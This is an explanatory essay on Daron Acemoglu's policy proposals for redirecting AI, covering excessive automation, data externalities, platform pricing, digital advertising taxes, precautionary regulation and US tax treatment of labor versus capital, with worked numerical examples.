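# Policy remedies in Acemoglu's "Harms of AI": redirecting AI technological change

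## What does "Harms of AI" propose, and why does it treat AI's direction as a choice?

"Harms of AI" is an essay that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, wrote for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. In the 2021 working paper that preceded the chapter, he argues that AI may do economic, political and social damage if it stays on its current path without regulation. The damage would come from how companies and governments develop and use the technology, not from anything inherent in it. He therefore proposes regulation and policies that redirect AI research, and he doubts that promoting competition would be enough.

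In the published chapter, *Harms of AI* (2023), Acemoglu sorts the possible harms into three groups. The first concerns control of information. Companies can learn enough about people to invade their privacy, charge each buyer the most they will pay, and exploit weaknesses people don't recognize in themselves. The second concerns work, where firms may automate too much, weaken human judgment, and monitor employees mainly to hold wages down. The third concerns democracy. Social media can spread falsehoods among like-minded users, governments can track dissidents, and workers whom employers no longer need lose some of their power to win political concessions. Acemoglu gives only a short paragraph to the danger of superhuman machines turning against people, calling such worries "somewhat overblown."

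Acemoglu writes that his arguments are theoretical and that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the mechanisms matter in practice. He believes several of the harms are real and may multiply, and he wants to study them early because some could be hard to reverse. So the policy case is that certain interventions would help if these mechanisms turn out to be strong.

### Tasks, machines and wages

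The labor argument rests on a model that Acemoglu built with the economist Pascual Restrepo. The model treats production as a range of tasks. Making textiles, for instance, involves cleaning, combing and spinning fibers, weaving the yarn, designing and dyeing the cloth, and marketing, transporting and selling it. For each task, a firm chooses between people and machines, and the state of technology determines which tasks machines can do. Automation in this model means machines taking over tasks from people.

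Automation affects workers in two opposing ways. It lowers costs, which raises output and so increases the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu calls this the productivity effect. But people also lose the automated tasks and crowd into a narrower set, where an extra hour of work may be worth less. This displacement effect always pulls wages down, and because of it, automation always reduces the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Wages themselves fall only if the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect.

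The size of the productivity effect depends on the gap between what workers and machines cost per unit of output in the tasks being automated. A worker's unit cost is the hourly wage divided by hourly output, and a machine's is its hourly rental cost divided by its hourly output. If the two are nearly equal, a firm may still switch to the machine, but it saves almost nothing that it could use to expand production. With almost nothing to offset displacement, the wage has to fall. If a minimum wage or a union agreement, for example, keeps the wage from falling, employment falls instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for such machines, which are good enough for firms to adopt but don't raise productivity much.

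New tasks have the opposite effect from automation. When a technology creates work in which people have an advantage over machines, it raises productivity and gives labor more to do, so employment, wages or both go up and the labor share rises. Acemoglu argues that automation and new tasks advanced together in the four decades after the Second World War, and wages grew robustly, but that from the 1980s automation continued while fewer new tasks appeared. He and Restrepo estimate that automation explains roughly 50 to 70 percent of the variance in US wage changes between 1980 and 2016. Nearly all of that automation predates AI, which spread quickly across American workplaces only after 2016. The estimate therefore supports the claim that the direction of technology matters for wages, but is little evidence of AI's own effect.

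### When automation is excessive

When automation lowers wages, it can hurt society as a whole as well as workers, even though the firm has cut its costs. In an invented example, a firm replaces a worker paid $20 an hour with a machine that does the same job for $19. Suppose the worker then stays idle and, as in Acemoglu's model, the idle time has no other use. Society gets the same output as before, but uses $19 of capital every hour to free labor that is worth nothing elsewhere. The firm gains $1 an hour and the worker loses $20, so society loses $19.

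The firm made the wrong choice for society because it responded to the wage rather than to the value of the worker's time in its next best use. The gap between the two is the labor market wedge, here the full $20. In a perfectly competitive labor market, the wedge would be zero. A worker at the margin would be indifferent between the job and the alternative, and firms' decisions would maximize net output, meaning production minus the cost of the capital used up. Excessive automation, that is, automation beyond the level that would maximize social welfare, therefore needs some imperfection to explain it.

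The result is sensitive to what happens next, as a few variations show.

| Machine's hourly cost | What the displaced worker produces per hour elsewhere | Firm's hourly saving | Change in society's net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | $0 | $1 | −$19 |
| $19 | $15 | $1 | −$4 |
| $19 | $20 | $1 | +$1 |
| $5 | $0 | $15 | −$5 |
| $5 | $15 | $15 | +$10 |

If the worker moves to a job that produces $20 an hour, the switch yields a small overall gain. A far cheaper machine shrinks the loss even when the worker stays idle. It also makes idleness less likely, an effect the table leaves out, because a saving of $15 an hour lets the firm cut prices and expand, which raises demand for labor in other tasks. Acemoglu therefore limits his criticism of automation as wasteful mostly to cases where the productivity gains are small. When the gains are large, he writes, net output rises even if some workers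 lose their jobs.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that idle time is worth nothing. People out of a job look after children, study and rest, and any value in that reduces the loss. Acemoglu also gives reasons the loss could be larger. Employed people may do more for their families, their communities and democracy than unemployed people do, and automation shifts income toward the owners of firms, which anyone who cares about inequality would count as a harm.

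Whether AI belongs in the top or bottom rows of the table is an empirical question. Acemoglu expected small gains because companies were applying AI to things people already do well, such as understanding language, recognizing faces and solving problems. He also cites research with David Autor and others that found reduced hiring at establishments that adopted AI, which he says is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it. Later progress in AI could undermine this premise more than any other in the essay, because some tasks move down the table each time capable systems get cheaper. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he applied the same test, saying that automation pays off only where machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, and that the costs of integrating them can cancel out the gains.

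Having AI take over routine work can lower output, even if it frees people for problems that need judgment, as is commonly argued. "Harms of AI" shows this with a small model in which people get better at one task by doing another. Output requires equal amounts of a routine task and a judgment task, and workers who split their time evenly produce one unit in total. AI can then do the routine task at a cost of 0.45 per unit, against 0.5 for a person. If workers move to the judgment task with their skills intact, net output rises to 1.1. If they lose 10 percent of their productivity because they no longer practice the routine task, net output is 0.99, slightly less than before. Firms may adopt the AI anyway, because a company that sells only the routine task does not bear the loss from reduced skill. Acemoglu compares this to students who stop learning arithmetic because they have calculators.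 The model does not measure how large such losses are in real jobs.

### Why the market would not correct itself

Acemoglu argues that research needs redirecting because inventors lack good reason to produce the better technologies on their own. He starts with the breadth of AI, a platform on which people can build many different things. In education, he writes, investment has gone into automated grading and online tools that replace some of what teachers do. The same techniques could help teachers adapt material in real time to students who find different parts of a course difficult. In health care, they could let nurses and general practitioners make more of the decisions. In his slides for an October 2021 talk, also titled *Harms of AI*, he points out that early computing pioneers such as Norbert Wiener, Douglas Engelbart and J. C. R. Licklider imagined machines that would empower people.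 He attributes the current path to a different vision, held by a few companies.

The uses of AI that researchers pursue depend on who will pay. A company that profits from collecting data or shedding labor will fund tools for doing so, and researchers will respond to that demand. In the example above, the firm would pay up to $20 an hour for a machine to replace labor worth nothing elsewhere, so an engineer can make money by inventing a machine that leaves society poorer. The people who would gain from different tools often struggle to outbid the firm. Consumers might want AI that protects their privacy, for example, but Acemoglu notes that their ability to pay is limited compared with the resources of corporations. Harmful uses also raise demand for research that makes them more effective, so the alternatives fall behind. More innovation won't correct this if it is guided by the same incentives.

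Acemoglu (2023) develops this part of the case further in *Distorted Innovation*, a lecture on innovation in general that compares the research markets produce with the research that would be best for society. His leading example is fossil fuels. When nobody pays for the damage from carbon emissions, too much research goes into fossil-fuel technology, and the bias can persist because past advances in a field can make further advances in it easier. He treats the labor market wedge as a distortion of the same type. Research is also distorted when some technologies sell at higher markups than others, because it then flows to the more profitable ones whatever their social value.

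Acemoglu argues that a government can correct a measurable distortion without knowing which invention will succeed, much as setting a carbon price requires an estimate of the damage from carbon but no opinion about the best battery. He largely accepts that governments have a poor record of picking winners, which is the standard objection to such policies, and he wants private firms and scientists to keep doing the experimenting and inventing. I find no gap in that logic, but it requires the distortion to be measurable. His estimates, which he calls suggestive, cover industrial automation, health care and energy, but not AI.

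Several of Acemoglu's reasons for expecting AI in particular to go wrong are not market failures. Large technology companies, which pay for most AI research, often have business models that substitute algorithms for people. Many researchers measure success by "human parity", or matching people at some narrow task, which leads them to build replacements. Executives may be too intent on cutting costs. Any of these could produce too much automation even in an economy without a wedge. In a companion essay, "Redesigning AI", quoted in MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*, he likewise complains that AI is on a path that automates too much and neglects human productivity. The causes most specific to AI are also among the hardest for him to measure. In *Distorted Innovation*, he concedes that it is harder to judge objectively whether a research community's enthusiasm is a fad than to measure a markup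 or an externality.

### The remedies

After arguing that the harms come from choices, Acemoglu turns to what governments might do about them. His proposals are brief, and closer to a list of starting points than to draft legislation:

- Change who controls data. He thinks a different distribution of these rights would ease or prevent most of the harms, though this fits privacy and surveillance better than it fits the $19 machine, which does the same damage whoever owns the data.
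- Remove from each person's data the parts that reveal things about other people, or restrict how platforms may use what they learn.
- Give consumers prominent, specific warnings that a platform can predict their preferences and may use this to sell them inferior products.
- Consider price controls or limits on price discrimination where a firm's data would let it capture everything the consumer gains from a purchase.
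- Discourage automation at the margin, where it raises productivity little, and encourage the creation of new labor-intensive tasks. He admits that regulators would struggle to tell the relevant uses of AI apart.
- Regulate in advance, and slow deployment, where harm would be difficult to undo, with political communication as the main candidate.

Acemoglu gives increased competition a limited role in this program because it helps only under particular conditions and can make some of the harms worse. He does not want to stop AI, which he calls a hugely promising platform, and he warns that governments and interest groups have done great economic damage by blocking new technologies. He also describes redirecting AI as "challenging."

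The remedies in "Harms of AI" do not include tax reform, although Acemoglu names the US tax code as a cause of excessive automation in his discussion of labor markets. The code taxes labor much more heavily than equipment and software, which encourages firms to adopt automation and researchers to develop more of it. He proposes tax changes in other work, including *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), which includes tax code reform among nine policy directions for encouraging AI that extends what workers can do.

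## How would rules on data and platforms work, and why is more competition not enough?

The case for regulating data starts from the fact that people resemble each other. When a woman lets a platform record what she buys and reads, the platform also learns something about her relatives, her neighbors and strangers with similar habits, none of whom agreed to it. Economists call this effect on other people a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how it affects privacy and the price of data, and "Harms of AI" uses a simple version of that model.

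### What one sale does to other people

Suppose a platform wants to estimate a characteristic of two users, such as income. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each user (the expected squared error of its guess) is 1. Each user's data measure her characteristic with noise as large as the variation in the characteristic, and the two users' characteristics have a correlation of 0.9. The platform earns $1 for each unit of uncertainty it removes about either user. User 1 values her privacy at $0.50 per unit, and user 2 values hers at $3 per unit.

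User 1's data remove 0.5 units of uncertainty about her, so she will sell them for $0.25. The same data remove 0.405 units of uncertainty about user 2. The platform therefore gets information worth $0.905 and gains $0.655 after paying user 1. User 2 sold nothing and receives nothing, but she loses $1.215 worth of privacy. User 1 breaks even, so society loses $0.56. If the data had revealed information only about user 1, society would have gained $0.25 from the sale.

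The sale also lowers the price user 2 would accept for her own data from $1.50 to $0.67, because the platform already knows much of what she wanted to hide. The platform still doesn't buy her data, which are worth less than $0.67 to it. If the data had no noise and the correlation were nearly perfect, the platform could buy both users' data for almost nothing, however much they cared about privacy. In this model, people may accept a low price only because others have already sold their data. Some economists instead treat people's willingness to give data away as evidence that they place little value on privacy.

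The loss occurs only if some people are like user 2. If both users valued their privacy at less than $1 per unit, the sales would be efficient, although the platform would take most of the gain. If the model is right, market prices can't be used to find out how common people like user 2 are.

### Cleaning the data, or limiting their use

Removing user 1's name from her data would not protect user 2, because the platform could still learn the pattern the two users share. Acemoglu and colleagues propose "decorrelation" instead. Users would send their data to a trusted mediator, who would subtract whatever reveals something about people who don't want to share and pass on the rest. The mediator needs user 2's data to do this, so she has to trust it with the information she wants to protect.

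The aim is to hide information about other people while still revealing information about the seller, which isn't possible when people are very similar. With a correlation of 0.9, user 1's characteristic shares 81 percent of its variation with user 2's, so data that reveal nothing about user 2 must exclude that 81 percent. Noise obscures most of the remaining 19 percent.

| | Raw data | Decorrelated data |
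|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed about user 1 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty removed about user 2 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Payment to user 1 | $0.25 | $0.009 |
| Platform's net gain | $0.655 | $0.009 |
| User 2's loss | $1.215 | $0 |
| Net effect on society | −$0.56 | +$0.009 |

In this example, decorrelation comes close to closing the market. It is better than leaving the market alone, but a ban would do almost as well. At a correlation of 0.1, the cleaned data would keep nearly all their value (0.49 of the original 0.5), but the raw data would also have revealed little about user 2. The scheme looks most useful where many weak correlations together reveal a lot about a user.

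Governments could also tax sales of personal data. A tax set separately for each person could block exactly the harmful sales, but the government would have to know how much everyone values privacy. A uniform tax needs less information but may stop useful sales along with harmful ones. Limits on how platforms use data avoid both problems. For instance, a rule could let a platform use what it learns from one user to serve that user but not to target another. Regulators would then have to check what a company's algorithms infer, which is harder than checking what data it collects.

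Most economists who study data have had the opposite worry, that too little of it is shared. Hal Varian, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, among others, emphasize that data don't get used up. Many hospitals can learn from one patient's record at once, so a market in which companies hoard data may share too little. Both effects can be real. In the example, benefits to outsiders of more than $0.56 would make the sale worthwhile. Resemblance between people also makes data useful for prediction, so a rule that removes it gives up some of those benefits. The conflict is milder when a platform needs to know only what users have in common. For that case Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues, in *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?*, design a mechanism that leaks as little as possible about individuals for any given amount learned about the group.

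The largest test of data rules so far is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It relies heavily on individual consent, which does little about data externalities. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15 percent soon afterwards, while the market for those vendors became about 17 percent more concentrated. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that serves online travel sites and found that it observed about 12.5 percent fewer consumers but could follow the remaining ones for longer. I take the burden on small firms seriously because of these studies, but they don't measure how much companies can still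 infer about people who opted out, which matters most in the model.

### Better products at higher prices

Data can also hurt the people it describes, even when it leads to better products. In the pricing model in "Harms of AI", customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with one firm at each end. A product that fits perfectly is worth $1 to a customer, and a misfit costs them $0.60 times the square of the distance between their taste and the product. Production costs nothing, and each firm charges $0.60. Misfit costs customers another $0.05 on average, so they keep $0.35 of the $0.95 total surplus.

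Now suppose one firm uses AI to learn the tastes of its existing customers, who are half the market. It makes each of them a perfectly fitting product and charges $1, the full amount it is worth to them. Its rival, which no longer competes with a standard product at $0.60, moves its own product to the middle of its half of the market and raises its price to about $0.96. Total surplus rises to about $0.994 because products fit better, but consumer surplus falls to $0.0125. As Acemoglu points out, the firm without the data can't hold down the prices of the firm that has them, and may raise its own prices too.

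A price cap would return some of the gain to customers. If the cap were set at the old price of $0.60, the first firm's customers would each keep $0.40 and also have products that fit. But the firm would earn no more per sale than before, so it would have little reason to build the system. A ban on charging different customers different prices would work less directly. The firm could comply by charging everyone $1, since each tailored product is worth that much to its buyer. But it could no longer cut prices only for the customers its rival was trying to win, so the rival would have more reason to undercut it.

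This is also the case where competition helps most. If both firms knew every customer's tastes, each could offer the same tailored product, and they would undercut each other until customers kept nearly the whole $1. Unequal access to data prevents this. But giving rivals access means spreading data about people who may never have agreed to share it.

### Manipulation and warnings

A platform may also learn which products look better than they are. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call this "glossiness". In their model, users slowly learn a product's true quality, while AI lets the platform identify the glossy products. If the glossiness fades quickly, AI helps consumers, because the platform has little to gain from deceiving them. If it lasts, the platform can profit from steering them toward worse products, and offering more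 products can intensify the manipulation.

Acemoglu wants warnings to be specific because a warning that helps people see through a particular product sooner would shorten the period in which manipulation is profitable. People who see only a general notice that a site uses AI still don't know which product to distrust.

### What a second platform changes

Competition normally helps sellers because buyers have to outbid each other. In *Competing Data Intermediaries*, Ichihashi shows that it would help consumers in the same way if they could give their data to only one company. The highest bidder would get the data, and the consumer would receive the full surplus. But several companies can hold the same data, so one of them can often obtain it without outbidding the rest.

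When Acemoglu and colleagues add a second platform to their model, they also assume that users prefer platforms with more people on them. A new platform may attract people whose data reveal a lot about privacy-conscious users, and pay them to share it. It may also split up people who would have been better off together. Someone who cares a little about privacy can leave a platform full of similar people, but then everyone loses some of the benefit of a larger network. In such cases total surplus is lower with two platforms than with one. In other cases competition helps. Splitting users up can raise the price of their data, and if the benefits of a large network are strong enough, the threat that everyone will leave can restrain a platform. Competition therefore doesn't reliably correct the externality, but the model doesn't show that it generally makes things worse.

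Acemoglu argues that platforms that maximize engagement benefit from filter bubbles and echo chambers, because people who stop to check a doubtful story interrupt its spread. A competing platform with the same source of revenue has the same incentive, and either one risks losing users if it slows them down. Manipulation creates a similar problem, since a platform that hides its glossiest products gives up sales.

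In 2026, however, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson included antitrust enforcement among their proposals for pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable. They want stricter scrutiny of mergers and action against predatory pricing (setting prices low to drive out competitors). Their reason is that start-ups build what they can sell to dominant firms, or what might get them acquired, so a few companies' business models spread through the industry.

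I think the two positions are consistent because they address different problems. Antitrust may help a company that wants to build a different kind of technology, but it doesn't stop one user's data from revealing information about another, and it doesn't create demand for pro-worker tools. If employers mostly want to replace workers, independent start-ups will sell them automation too. The earlier position also didn't rule out antitrust, since the 2021 working paper said only that promoting competition "may be insufficient."

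In *How to Fix the Platform Economy*, published in Diplomatic Courier in 2023, Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson called for breaking up the largest platforms and letting users take their social networks with them to a rival. They considered it even more important to change how platforms make money.

US courts have been cautious about breakups. In September 2025, a federal judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered the company to share some search and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Two months later, another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The Google order fits the pricing model, where a rival needs data to compete. The externality makes the order less attractive, because more companies will hold information derived from people's searches.

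### Taxing digital advertising

*The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) makes the most concrete proposal for changing how platforms make money: a flat 50 percent tax on a company's annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million, starting with revenue earned in the United States. The tax would apply to revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can shift profits to tax havens. Subscription income would be exempt. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that breaking up Meta would leave the effects on mental health and misinformation much the same if its parts kept the same business model.

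The rate is high because the tax's main purpose is to make companies change, not to raise money. A company with $2 billion in US digital advertising revenue and a profit of $600 million would owe $750 million, and would lose money unless it raised its prices or found other income. The economist Paul Romer has proposed a graduated version that exempts the first $5 billion and rewards large companies for splitting up. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a low threshold because smaller platforms can do the same damage.

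Existing taxes are too small to show whether this would work. According to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?*, Maryland's rates run from 2.5 to 10 percent, and the state collected about $93 million in 2022 and $82.5 million in 2023. Companies have challenged the tax in several lawsuits, and in August 2025 an appeals court struck down a provision that stopped them from passing the cost on to customers through added fees. Passing on the cost is also a serious problem for the larger proposal, because if platforms charge more for ads, a local restaurant pays the tax and the platform keeps its business model. Such taxes also face diplomatic pressure. Canada withdrew a broader 3 percent digital services tax after President Trump said he would end trade talks over it.

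Even a successful tax would deal with only some of the harms. Subscription platforms would have less reason to keep people outraged, but they could still use data to charge each subscriber as much as possible, as in the pricing model.

### Acting before the harm is clear

Acemoglu uses the term "precautionary regulatory principle" for regulating in advance where harm would be hard to undo. His main example is politics, because a weakened democracy may be unable to pass the laws needed to repair it.

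Acemoglu and Lensman later formalized this idea in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society learns by waiting. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and expand gradually.

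In the main example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent, and a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. When potential damage is small relative to a sector's output, faster progress favors faster adoption.

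Companies would move too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm they ignore. If that harm equals a sector's whole output, the formula gives an initial tax of about 36 percent of output a year in the slower-growth case and 250 percent in the faster one. The tax jumps because the formula divides by the gap between the rate at which society discounts the future, set at 4 percent, and the technology's growth rate, and this gap shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2. I would therefore put little weight on the 40- and 60-year figures, although the argument for gradual adoption doesn't depend on them.

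A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption, but it can't ensure that lower-risk sectors adopt first. The companies that adopt first are those that risk the least themselves, and they may endanger others most. In the 2023 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. They suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while barring high-risk ones until a set date. This would turn the precautionary principle into a usable rule, provided that regulators can tell which sectors are high-risk.

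The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. If the harms show up mainly through use, slowing adoption also delays the evidence. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations holding companies liable after the fact works better than restricting them in advance. That seems right for harms with an identifiable victim and a company that can pay. It is much less convincing for damage to an election or a political system, where a court would struggle to put a price on the loss and no payment could undo it.

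## Does the US tax code favor automation, and what would rebalancing it do?

Taxes can lead a firm to buy a machine it would not otherwise want. Suppose a worker and a machine would cost the same without taxes. If the government takes a quarter of what the firm spends on the worker and hardly any of the return on the machine, the machine becomes cheaper, although it is no more productive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, measure this gap in the United States and calculate which taxes would be best. They estimate an effective tax rate on labor of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on software and equipment, the capital most involved in automation, fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

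### Measuring the two rates

The effective tax rate on labor or capital combines all the taxes and deductions that separate what it yields from what its supplier keeps. For capital, these include corporate tax, personal taxes on dividends, capital gains and interest, and deductions for the cost of investment.

The timing of deductions greatly affects the after-tax return on an investment. Suppose a company that pays 21 percent tax buys a $100 machine, which brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. If the company deducts the $100 when the income arrives, it pays tax on a $10 profit and its return falls from 10 percent to 7.9 percent. Under full expensing, it deducts the $100 at once and saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs it a net $79. A year later it pays $23.10 in tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90. That is a 10 percent return on $79, so the corporate tax hasn't reduced its return.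 If the company borrows the money and deducts the interest too, the tax system can subsidize the machine. More generous deductions account for about half of the fall in the tax rate on capital since 2000.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that labor is taxed at 25.5 percent. They count the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an income tax of about 10 percent, the average for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. They also count part of the spending on health insurance and other benefits as a tax, because workers value a dollar of it at about 65 cents. Their higher estimate, 33.5 percent, adds 8 points for the government benefits that people lose when they take a job.

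The labor rate applies to everything an employer spends on a worker, while the capital rate applies only to the return left after depreciation, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the bias. Suppose equipment loses 14 percent of its value a year and investors require 4 percent after tax. At a 10 percent tax rate, $100 of equipment must earn $18.44 a year: $14 for depreciation, $4 for investors and $0.44 for the government. Raising the rate to 26.65 percent would increase the equipment's annual cost by only about 5.5 percent. Capital taxes matter more in the paper's model, which assumes that capital depreciates by 5.5 percent a year. The actual figures are about 14 percent for equipment and 23 percent for software.

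### The best taxes on labor and capital

The model looks for the taxes that would pay for a fixed amount of government spending at the least cost to welfare. They satisfy two formulas:

- Capital: τₖ / (1 − τₖ) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εₖ)
- Labor: τₗ / (1 − τₗ) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × (1 / εₗ) − ρ / (1 + μ)

Here τ is a tax rate, ρ is the labor market wedge as a share of the wage, and μ reflects the value of extra public revenue. The supply elasticity ε is the percentage change in the labor or capital supplied when the share of the return kept after tax rises by one percent. The more a tax reduces supply, the lower it should be. The wedge lowers the optimal labor tax further, because firms already employ too few people.

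Acemoglu and colleagues use elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor. They set the wedge at 0.15 because studies find that job loss causes lasting earnings losses of 5 to 25 percent. In the solution, μ/(1+μ) is about 0.236. Dividing this by the capital elasticity gives 0.363, which corresponds to a capital tax of 26.65 percent. Dividing it by the labor elasticity gives 0.337, and subtracting 0.115 for the wedge leaves 0.223, which corresponds to a labor tax of 18.22 percent.

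Without the wedge, and with μ unchanged, the best labor tax would be 25.2 percent, almost exactly the actual rate. The labor and capital taxes would then raise more than the government needs, so both rates could fall a little while staying close to each other. The case for taxing labor less than capital therefore rests on the wedge, since the similar elasticities alone would justify roughly equal taxes.

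The paper compares the tax system of the 2010s with the best taxes and with three more modest reforms.

| | 2010s system | Best taxes | Automation tax only | Automation tax and lower capital tax | Automation tax and lower labor tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | 10% | 26.65% | 10% | 8.39% | 10% |
| Labor tax | 25.5% | 18.22% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.89% |
| Automation tax | 0 | 0 | 10.15% | 12.90% | 13.07% |
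| Change in employment | – | +4.02% | +1.14% | +1.59% | +1.96% |
| Labor share of income | 56.00% | 56.78% | 57.93% | 58.44% | 58.54% |
| Change in net output | – | +0.44% | −0.10% | +0.16% | +0.20% |
| Change in welfare | – | +0.38% | +0.09% | +0.14% | +0.18% |

The best taxes raise employment by 4.02 percent, but the welfare gain is much smaller, equivalent to a 0.38 percent rise in consumption. The time and effort people give up when they work more offset most of their extra earnings. The model leaves out any benefit of employment to families and communities.

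### A tax on automation, not on robots or capital

The automation tax in the table is an extra tax on capital, applied only where capital replaces labor in tasks that people still do comparatively well. At 10.15 percent, it would raise the cost of a machine from $19 to $20.93 an hour, so a firm would keep a worker who costs $20 an hour. A machine that costs $5 an hour would be exempt if it did a task that machines clearly do better. Keeping the worker in the first case reduces output only a little and raises employment, which is too low when the tax system is biased against labor.

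A robot tax would also apply to the $5 machine, and a general capital tax would raise the cost of all capital. Both would discourage firms from using more or better machines in tasks they have already automated. That investment displaces no workers, and it raises output, which increases the demand for labor in other tasks. This is why, in the model, an automation tax can be combined with a lower capital tax. The capital tax cut alone would encourage this investment but also lead firms to automate more tasks, which the automation tax prevents.

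In the baseline model, an automation tax is unnecessary if the taxes on labor and capital are already optimal. Firms' costs for workers and machines then reflect the costs to society, so firms automate the right tasks without further intervention. Acemoglu and colleagues note two exceptions. Firms may still automate too much if the labor market wedge is larger in some tasks than in others. And if past policy has steered technology toward automation, the government may need to subsidize research into new tasks and temporarily discourage research into automation.

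Most economists who study robot taxes focus instead on inequality. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a government should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning find that inequality can justify a robot tax, but that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads. By contrast, *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarizes Uwe Thuemmel as finding that governments should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap and inequality widens. For AI, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. The 2020 model has only one type of worker, so it can't address who gains and who loses.

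### Could anyone administer it?

Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who commented on the paper when Brookings published it, doubted that tax authorities could identify the tasks where automation should be taxed. They can distinguish software from buildings, but they may not be able to tell a program that helps an accountant from one that replaces her. Companies would also relabel their investments to avoid the tax. In the other published comment, Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago noted that after Congress let firms deduct equipment faster, consultants began helping companies reclassify parts of new buildings as short-lived assets. He predicted that an automation tax would create plenty of work for accountants.

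Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of the automation tax needed more thought. He replied that the best labor and capital taxes would make it unnecessary, and that if it proved impractical, cutting payroll taxes and the subsidy to capital would still help. This is a large concession, because the automation tax is meant for governments that can't fully reform their main taxes. All three modest reforms in the table depend on the automation tax.

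Taxes that are easier to measure target automation less precisely. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, because auditors can check how many tokens a company uses. But this tax would charge a teacher preparing a lesson at the same rate as a company replacing its call center, and a robot tax has the same flaw. South Korea's "robot tax," often described as the first, worked through an existing tax credit for investment in automation, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

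Katz also worried about foreign competition. A machine that cuts a factory's costs only slightly may still keep it from losing customers to a foreign rival. He cited research on France by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that automation raised employment in industries facing international competition but not in others. The paper's model leaves out foreign trade, and the published discussion records no reply to this objection. The objection is serious for manufacturing but weaker for work that must be done near the customer.

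### How easily does capital disappear?

The finding that capital should be taxed more than labor depends on a capital supply elasticity of 0.65, which Acemoglu and colleagues take from studies of wealth taxes in Europe. Zwick called this assumption nonstandard and pointed to another study with estimates of 6 to 14. Robert Hall, a Stanford economist, thought the supply of capital was very elastic and the best capital tax might be around 10 percent. Acemoglu replied that individual firms may find capital easily, but total saving responds much less. His coauthor Pascual Restrepo added that the gains remain at higher elasticities.

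With the paper's other assumptions unchanged, its formulas imply that the tax system of the 2010s was biased against labor only if the elasticity of capital was below about 2.8. At the 5 percent capital tax that followed the 2017 reform, the threshold rises to about 5.9. The conclusion holds for an elasticity of one or two, but not for the range that Zwick cited. Zwick also objected that the model has a wedge in the labor market but none in the capital market. When Acemoglu and colleagues add an equal capital wedge, the employment and welfare gains fall by about half.

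Zwick also objected that the value of expensing depends on interest rates, because it lets a firm take its deductions earlier without increasing their total. For a company that pays 21 percent tax and would otherwise deduct a $100 machine in five equal annual amounts starting now, expensing is worth about $1.55 at an interest rate of 4 percent and $0.41 at 1 percent. The paper discounts future deductions at the historical average rate of a little over 4 percent, although interest rates in the 2010s were low. Zwick also feared that using taxes actually paid made the tax rate on capital look too low, because firms that deduct more now will pay more later. Recent government estimates ease this worry because they follow a new investment over its whole life and are also low.

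### Do tax breaks for investment reduce employment?

The economist Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper had no direct evidence on how taxes affect automation. Studies of bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct some or all of an investment's cost immediately, come closer to providing it.

The 2020 model predicts that such tax breaks raise employment overall but create few jobs for the money. The capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by an estimated 1.01 percent, at a cost of $162,851 in revenue per job. The model predicts that a labor tax cut with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job.

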